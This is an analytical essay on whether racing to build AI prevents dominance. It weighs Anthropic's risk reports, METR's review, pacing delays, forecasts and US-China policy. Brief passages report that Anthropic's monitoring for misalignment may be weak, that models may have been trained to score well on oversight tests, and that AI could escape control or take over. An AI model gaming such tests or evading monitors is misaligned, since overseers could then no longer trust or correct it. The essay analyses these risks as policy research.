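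In August 2026 Anthropic published the second of the reports that version 3.0 requires. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which affected its protection against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic had given these classifiers as its main example of what its policy had achieved.

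In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

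METR's reason matters more here than its verdict. If models are safe chiefly because they can't yet do serious damage, then each gain in capability makes them less safe, and racing brings those gains sooner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger. A developer could therefore go from low risk to high risk without lowering its standards.

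The review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of the conclusions changed. METR had better terms for its review of another chapter, published in November, with extensive private data and the right to reveal whether any findings depended on material that Anthropic had redacted. Few companies in any industry publish this much criticism of themselves, and Anthropic would probably not have invited it without a reputation for safety to protect, which counts in favour of the race to the top.

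The weaknesses that METR found are harder to connect to competition. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. More time would help, and competition leaves developers less of it. But a slow, careful monopolist would be using the same immature methods in 2026.

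### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement disputing the idea that Anthropic is different from other AI developers. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to be first with self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control or give a few people too much power. It also accuses Anthropic of using its image to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November.

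Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, safety researchers, and accelerationists who want AI as soon as possible. This range shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it makes the statement less useful as a judgement on safety, because accelerationists and people who want a pause would ask Anthropic to do opposite things. A few signatories also run AI businesses.

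Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but the signatories' word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced with a long public explanation. The word better suits an earlier change that widened a footnote. The lobbying charge has some support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

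The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the company of recklessly trying to build self-improving AI and consolidate power, contrary to its safety branding. The group's director, Dan Hendrycks, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is the charge that bears most directly on racing to prevent dominance, and Sutskever and Brockman made much the same objection to Musk in 2017.

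Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement point by point. Ten days later, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to prove that a careful developer can also succeed commercially, and to get its rivals to compete on safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. He doesn't say how many, and the remark is at least partly about Anthropic's lead.

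The spokesperson's answer and the critics' charge can both be true. A good reputation for safety attracts researchers, customers and investors, and Anthropic can use the talent and money they bring both to raise standards and to build more powerful AI sooner. Amodei judges Anthropic by whether it has made the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. By that test, the frameworks that others copied count in its favour, but any time the world has lost because Anthropic sped up the whole field counts against it.

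## Does another competitor bring AGI sooner?

Another competitor probably does bring AGI sooner. Amodei more or less admits this about Anthropic when he writes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, though he doesn't estimate by how much. The effect depends heavily on when a company joins. OpenAI has had eleven years to draw money and people into AI. Some forecasters now expect AI to automate AI research in 2027, which is too soon for a company founded today to change much.

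### How a competitor speeds up the field

A new developer raises money, some of which would not otherwise have gone to AI, and spends much of it on chips. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that steadily cheaper computing drives AI progress in the long run and growing investment drives it in the short run. But chip factories take years to build, so a newcomer's money at first mostly raises the price of chips that another developer would have bought anyway, and increases the supply only later.

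Developers also help their rivals by proving that a method works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the training method secret, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good. DeepSeek had to work out its own method, but it could spend money on the search knowing that a working method existed.

Rivals also push one another to release models early and keep developing new ones, a pressure the companies' employees described in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Competition for researchers raises pay, which draws physicists and mathematicians into AI who would otherwise have stayed at universities.

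### Google's response to ChatGPT

In late 2022 Google had language models roughly as good as OpenAI's. It had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had let only a limited number of outsiders try it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's, so the company was moving more cautiously.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's managers declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard before the release called it a "pathological liar". In April, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, which had worked separately since 2014.

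ChatGPT clearly made Google release a chatbot sooner. It is less clear that it brought AGI forward by nearly as much, because releasing one product early doesn't speed up everything after it by the same amount. ChatGPT was only a small technical advance, since OpenAI had already been selling access to similar models. Google had also been training very large models before it felt threatened.

The effect on investment was probably more important, but it took longer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, barely increased its spending on buildings and equipment at first after the code red, from about $31 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2023. It then spent $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, benefited sooner. Its data-centre revenue roughly tripled in the year to January 2024, from $15 billion to more than $47 billion.

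Some of this boom would have happened without OpenAI, because another company would eventually have released a popular chatbot. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the field. It released Claude in March 2023, when OpenAI's products had narrowed the gap between Claude and what the public could already use. Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom only until another company released a chatbot. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's release may have brought the boom forward by a year or so, and AGI by less.

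### Do new companies only divide the talent?

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the number of experienced AI researchers in the world stayed the same. A new company that only takes people from an existing one might not speed up AI development, and could even slow progress at the frontier.

Suppose a company's research output is the square root of its number of researchers, because larger teams duplicate more work. One company with 900 researchers then produces 30 units a year. If those researchers split into two companies of 450, each produces about 21. The frontier moves 29% more slowly if the two companies learn nothing from each other, and 41% faster if each can use everything the other discovers. The split leaves the pace unchanged if each can use about 41% of the other's results.

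This assumes that each new company has as many chips as the old one. If the two also split the old company's chips, and chips and researchers matter equally, each produces only 15 units. Even if they shared every result, they would only match the single company.

So a newcomer that adds no people or money to the field probably doesn't bring AGI sooner. That may describe Anthropic in 2021, when it had a small team drawn largely from OpenAI, but not now that it has thousands of employees and billions of dollars to spend on computing every quarter. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, but it is hard to believe that all of it would have.

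### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of time

A recent decision by Anthropic offers a rare chance to estimate how a single developer's choices affect AGI timelines. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

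The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run, not its research. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods and use them in January, so the model they train then should be better than the one they would have trained in November. They do lose the new model's help with their research for six weeks. As a rough check, suppose the new model would make overall progress 6% faster than the current one does. Going without it for 42 days would delay progress by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days.

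Pretraining may not be what limits developers' progress. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), members of the same group think further training of existing pretrained models could plausibly produce an AI that fully automates AI research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may slow it down more than the pause does.

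This estimate gives some support to the claim that one developer has little effect on timelines, but it covers only one decision by a company that kept its researchers and chips busy. It doesn't measure how much later AGI would come if Anthropic had never existed, or if it stopped all its research tomorrow.

A leading developer that stops completely directly delays the frontier by at most the length of its lead. If it is three months ahead, the next developer reaches the same point three months later. The others might also slow down a little, because they would face less pressure and have fewer new ideas to copy. A follower that stops can delay the frontier only in these indirect ways.

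A company that stops could achieve more if others followed. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops improving capabilities, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the others don't stop too. Irving was answering the writer Scott Alexander, who opposes campaigns that mainly ask companies to stop on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says one point in dispute is whether racing uses up valuable time at all.

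The two or three days also weaken a common excuse for hurrying. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It may be substantial commercially, because customers can buy a rival's newer model in the meantime. But if six weeks of extra care delays dangerous capabilities by less than a week, a developer that races only to stop a rival from dominating can take those six weeks with little risk to that goal.

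### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other new measure is shorter but could matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. BNN Bloomberg presents Anthropic's shorter period as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models.

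*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Lifland's estimates are for two earlier milestones.

| Measure | Milestone | Median or modelled delay | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
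| 14-day wait for each new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
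| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model, and so interrupts the loop in which AI helps to build better AI each time. It still adds only weeks, since researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a deliberately generous estimate by assuming that nothing improves during the waits. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, the waits add up to 84 days.

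All the estimates in the table come from versions of one group's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If Anthropic waited while OpenAI didn't, OpenAI could overtake it, and the field as a whole would slow down less.

### Would going slower cause a sudden jump later?

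Some people defend fast development by arguing that slowing down now would make progress more abrupt later. Chips would pile up while developers held back, and whoever resumed could use them all at once. This unused computing power is called an overhang. Altman made the argument in February 2023, writing that reaching AGI sooner might make the final stage more gradual because less computing power would be sitting unused.

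Suppose half of AI progress comes from more chips and half from better algorithms. Developers stop all training and research for a year, but chip factories keep running. When developers resume, they have a year's worth of extra chips, so their first big training run makes up about six months of progress. They end up six months behind where they would have been, instead of twelve. If they had stopped only training and continued research, they could make up nearly the whole year.

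The jump is a real drawback, but the world also gets a year to prepare for it. Larsen and colleagues point out that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Developers might also lift the limits gradually, which may prevent a jump. Larsen and colleagues worry more about unused algorithms, because someone could leak or steal them, or a company that broke the rules could use them to catch up very quickly. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, therefore prefers to restrict how companies use new models internally without stopping them from training the next ones.

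The argument about chips was stronger when companies made them mainly for other purposes. Now chips are becoming more plentiful in large part because of developers' own spending. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres, which will create far more of the spare computing power that Altman had hoped to avoid. If developers slowed down, they would probably order fewer chips. The chip overhang would be much smaller if wolajacy is right that a pause would frighten investors enough to cause an "AI winter", which wolajacy offers as a reason to press on.

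### How much time is left?

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several forecasters to shorten their timelines in November 2026. Davidson called his own change a "strong update". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, previously gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher bar than AGI.

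Their methods give somewhat different dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line points to the second half of 2027, while extending staff reports of how much AI helps them points to mid-2028. When their full model is limited to runs that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027.

Other forecasts cover a wide range:

- Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence without a slowdown.
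- According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.
- ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures Project's model and got February 2029 for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything.

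In the last forecast, ronbodkin argues that AI will be slow to learn which research results have real value and which merely score well on tests. If AI instead learns this as fast as it learns other research skills, the date moves from February 2029 to June 2027. This one assumption shifts the date by twenty months, far more than any of the delays in the table. Most of these forecasters are also reacting to the same report about the same company, so they could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

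### What is extra time worth?

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down because he thinks developers can now use the time better. He writes that the idea "made little sense" in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment problems was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he now places a high value on an extra year or two. Even the longest waits in the table would add much less time than that.

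His reasoning is fairly convincing for alignment research, but in 2023 governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, and companies to secure their data centres against spies. These jobs take years, and nobody needed a dangerous model to begin them.

A competitor's effect also depends on where in the process it saves time. If ChatGPT brought the whole sequence of models forward by six months, researchers still had just as long to study each generation, although governments had six months less overall. If a competitor instead shortens the last stage before AGI from twelve months to six, researchers have half as long to study the most informative models. An existing frontier developer that speeds up in 2027 could therefore do more harm than a newcomer did in 2022, even if both bring AGI forward by the same amount.

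Waiting also does harm, because people are dying of diseases that AI might help to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares deciding when to build superintelligence to a heart patient deciding when to have bypass surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once, and a more skilful surgeon might become available later, but each day without treatment carries a small risk of death.

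A cruder calculation suggests how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to save lives overall. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is extremely optimistic. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, a year of safety work would have to remove more than 7.5% of the risk.

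## Does the argument hold when the feared winner is China?

Some advocates of racing fear that a country, rather than a company, will win. They want the United States to reach superintelligence before China, because whichever country gets there first might dominate the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive in war as the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end.

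Amodei took a similar view that October. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI by building quickly, guarding its supply chain and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He still insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he now also wants companies to slow down.

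Companies also bring up China when they ask for lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the American government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop safety rules because they expect speed to make them more secure. He disputes all three assumptions the policy depends on: that speed brings a lasting lead, that the rules slow developers down, and that being ahead makes a country safer overall.

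### Spending a lead on safety

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, recounts Aschenbrenner's answer to the worry that racing makes AI less safe. He thought the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead when necessary, for example by doing extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. He thought Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

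Suppose China will build dangerously capable AI in 24 months, and American developers, at their normal speed, will build it in 21. The American developers can then pause for three months before China catches up. Racing could lengthen that pause.

| Scenario | United States gets there | China gets there | Longest American pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody races | Month 21 | Month 24 | 3 months |
| Only the United States races | Month 15 | Month 24 | 9 months |
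| China speeds up in response | Month 15 | Month 20 | 5 months |
| China steals the American model | Month 15 | Month 15 | None |

In the second scenario, racing loses no time overall, because a full American pause still ends in month 24. It moves six months of work from before the dangerous stage to during it, when researchers can study the systems that worry them. If Amodei is right that safety researchers learn much more from capable models than from weak ones, this shift could be worthwhile.

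But the lead helps only if it isn't lost to theft or copying and the leader uses it for safety work. Suppose each condition has a 50% chance of being met, whether or not anyone races. The expected pause is then a quarter of the longest possible pause, so racing raises it from 0.75 to 2.25 months. The United States gives up six months of earlier preparation for certain and gains an average of 1.5 months of later work. That trade is worthwhile only if a month of work at the dangerous stage is worth at least four months of earlier preparation. If China speeds up as in the third scenario, the average gain is only half a month, and a month at the dangerous stage has to be worth at least twelve earlier months.

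Aschenbrenner devoted a whole essay to American laboratories' poor security against theft. RAND's judgement about state hackers suggests that theft is still a serious problem. Chinese developers can also catch up through published research and distillation. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures end in early 2025, and they may exaggerate how far China caught up because test scores tend to bunch together near the maximum. Moonshot's best model was still about three months behind in December 2026. A lead of that size has lasted quite well, but nobody has shown that racing would extend it to nine months.

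The US government also shows little sign of wanting to give up any of its modest lead for the sake of safety. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Widening the lead with export controls

The United States can also widen its lead by slowing China down. Since 2022 it has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. In the example above, delaying China from month 24 to month 30 would allow the same nine-month pause as racing, and American AI would still arrive in month 21. Export controls therefore offer much of what Aschenbrenner wanted from a larger lead without making American developers hurry.

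But Chinese companies can get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department issued a rule against such arrangements on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify who is using their chips. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements in five countries where the government sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

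China may still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but it has ordered few. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, explained that China was trying to build its own chip industry and was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The export controls probably help keep China behind for now, but they also give it a strong reason to stop depending on American chips. They do nothing to ensure that American developers use the extra time for safety.

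### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would be dangerous in three ways. The simplest is that the United States, which is ahead now, might lose if it frightens China into making a much greater effort.

Winning may also bring less power than racers expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner wouldn't obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage. To disarm a nuclear rival, a country might have to find and destroy the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks the rival could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the United States has less reason to race, because it would gain less by winning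 and have less to fear from a Chinese victory.

The second danger is war, which the fear of losing the race could cause even if the winner couldn't dominate. Governments can count missiles and planes but have no reliable way to measure each other's AI, so two rivals might both believe they would win a war. One might also have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it. A race could encourage governments to let AI make nuclear decisions because people would be too slow. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating a nuclear launch.

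Rendall and colleagues acknowledge reasons to doubt that a country falling behind would attack first. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power is extraordinarily risky. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would make an existing dispute more dangerous. Aschenbrenner's plan seems to depend on China not attacking while it watches the United States build superintelligence.

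The third danger is that both countries lose control of AI. A race cuts into safety work and makes governments more secretive and less willing to cooperate on safety. A lead is supposed to reduce this danger, so a country that races for one and then doesn't use it for safety work is less safe than if it had never raced. But a government that accepts all this might still race if it is sure that China will deploy AGI anyway, as the players do in Tan's model.

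Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing "is not in anyone's self-interest", because cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, could also keep a rival from dominating and would be much less likely to end in catastrophe. Their conclusion is right if such cooperation is possible. If China would refuse or cheat, the choice is harder than they suggest, because the United States would have to choose between a dangerous race and a future in which China might lead.

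### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The public evidence that the Chinese government is racing is fairly weak. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor public statements that China means to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who blames "US-associated actors" for almost all the talk of such a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies, some of which profit from fear of China.

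China's behaviour mostly fits this view. Its leading developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, including Americans. The government also hasn't bought every H200 chip it could get, as it probably would have if it were desperate to reach superintelligence first. Its "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, focuses on spreading AI through the economy.

There is also some evidence that China is racing toward AGI. China has planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites reports that the Bank of China announced a trillion-yuan investment and that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice looks like an early step toward secrecy. The weak demand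 for H200s could also mean that Beijing is protecting its own chipmakers for a longer contest. The lack of an official announcement doesn't rule out a race, since a government racing secretly wouldn't announce it.

Most likely, several Chinese companies are trying hard to build AGI, but their government hasn't started a crash programme. This undermines the claim that the United States must race because China already is. It doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner, though, because a follower that isn't racing can still overtake a leader that stops for longer than its lead.

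American policy should depend on how China would respond if American developers sped up or slowed down, and China's behaviour today is weak evidence of that. Rendall and colleagues worry that China will feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that a race is under way. Chinese officials can apply Aschenbrenner's reasoning too, and they have at least as much reason to fear American dominance as Americans have to fear Chinese dominance.

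### Forty-three simulated races

People have also acted out the race in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and technology companies trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

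In the games, companies usually sided with their own governments, which split the players into an American bloc and a Chinese one. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Yet teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so several ended up with power. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies generally raced too, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally.

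These results support two objections to the larger-lead claim: rivals steal leads, and losers may fight before the leader can use its lead. But players usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, and deception was common even after they had agreed to slow down. Still, almost all the games that ended well involved coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

The games are weak evidence about how governments would behave. The findings come from three facilitators' recollections rather than a controlled experiment. Most players were American or European and felt less at ease playing Chinese officials, so the Chinese side may reflect what Westerners expect of it. The designers also built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether the two countries would choose to race. Players may also be too willing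 to fight because a war in the game causes no real destruction.

The facilitators became more worried about a direct war over AI and more willing to accept China "winning", especially if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states. They came to believe that a promise to preserve the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good result. If both sides could believe it, that promise would directly address each side's fear of being dominated.

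### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit how fast they develop it. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement still used the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

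The United States had first proposed the incident channel at talks that left out export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Leaving them out may have made agreement easier, but they are the American policy that most directly affects China's pace. A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology leaders (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

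Contact continued anyway, and on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. This would reduce the danger of automated war if both armies comply. The agreement goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to AsiaOne, Bessent added that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

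An incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an attack by the other country's escaped AI system for an act of war, but it wouldn't show either government whether the other had slowed down. The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found that American elections often disrupted long-term strategy, so an agreement that relies on personal friendship may not last. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

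### Does American dominance count?

Seeking American dominance to prevent Chinese dominance replaces one possible unipolar outcome with another. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that export controls would largely decide whether the world became "unipolar or bipolar". He preferred the unipolar world, in which the United States and its allies might gain "a commanding and long-lasting lead". Allies could perhaps check one another, but only if they had comparable AI of their own, and the leading developers are all American.

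An advocate could reply that American dominance would be much better than Chinese dominance. That may well be true, but the argument is then about who dominates rather than whether anyone does. Suppose that without racing there is a 20% chance of Chinese dominance and a 10% chance of American dominance. Racing changes these to 10% and 30%, so the total chance of a unipolar outcome rises from 30% to 40%. Give a multipolar world a value of 1, a Chinese-dominated world 0.2 and an American-dominated one 0.7, and ignore the risk of war or misaligned AI. The expected value is 0.81 without racing and 0.83 with it, so racing is slightly better even though it makes dominance more likely. If American dominance is worth less than 0.6, racing is worse.

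That value has to allow for the possibility, raised by Rendall and colleagues, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. Suppose a benign American-dominated world is worth 0.8 and an American dictatorship 0.2, the same as Chinese dominance. If the chance of dictatorship is 20%, American dominance is worth 0.68 on average, and racing is still better. At 40%, it is worth 0.56, and racing is worse. People in other countries, who can't vote in American elections, might reasonably choose lower values throughout.

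Wanting an American lead large enough to allow a pause but too small for dominance is also consistent with preventing a unipolar outcome, but a lead that allows a pause can also allow dominance. With the 3.6-month doubling time used earlier and a leader progressing twice as fast, a nine-month lead makes its systems 32 times as capable as its rival's. China couldn't know in advance whether the United States would give up that advantage by pausing or use it to dominate, so it would have good reason to treat even a well-intentioned American lead as a threat.

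## Can dominance be prevented without racing?

Racing can at best put another company close behind the leader. Laws and agreements could limit what a leader does with its lead, or how fast the lead grows, without requiring anyone to race. Some of these measures could prevent dominance better than another competitor would, but by December 2026 companies and governments had tried only the mildest of them.

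### Two rules for whoever leads

Instead of trying to keep several companies level, Cotra suggests two legal requirements:

1. An AI company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally.
2. It must train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

The first rule is meant to prevent exclusive access. Even if the leader's best model were hundreds of times as capable as anyone else's, governments and rivals could buy it and use it to defend themselves. A second developer would give them that protection only if its models kept up with the leader's.

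A company could get around the rule by charging a prohibitive price, or by selling a little access while running a million copies itself, so regulators would have to set terms for both price and access. A harder problem is that some models may be too dangerous to sell. Anthropic has paused general releases until its misuse filters improve, but after 14 days it allows itself to use a new model for capabilities research. Cotra's rule would make the company choose between selling such a model and leaving it unused. Governments also hold models back. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Selling only to vetted buyers, such as governments and rival developers, would reduce the risk of misuse, but it would also help the rivals' research,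 which might speed up the field.

The second rule targets secret loyalties and AI that obeys a leader personally. It could help where a second developer wouldn't, such as when a president wants obedient AI soldiers. But the law is often unclear, and the people most able to abuse AI may also be able to change the law. The rule wouldn't stop a company from gaining power legally, and in a dictatorship it could make AI more useful to the dictator.

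Cotra notes that a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. For the first, inspectors would need to know every model a company runs, perhaps by checking whether its declared models account for all its computing. For the second, they would need the training data.

### Sharing the winnings, paying for the damage

In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. If a company had to give away half of any annual profit above 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion, it would owe nothing today, so signing would cost it little. If its profit reached $3 trillion, it would owe $900 billion.

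A windfall clause makes losing the race less frightening for the public, but it may do little to reduce the companies' incentive to race. In Tan's model, the smallest prize worth racing for rises to 62.5 if the losing company gets 40% of the prize, but only to about 21 if the public gets that share, because the losing company still gets nothing. Companies would race less if they owned large stakes in one another, but they would also have less reason to compete on price.

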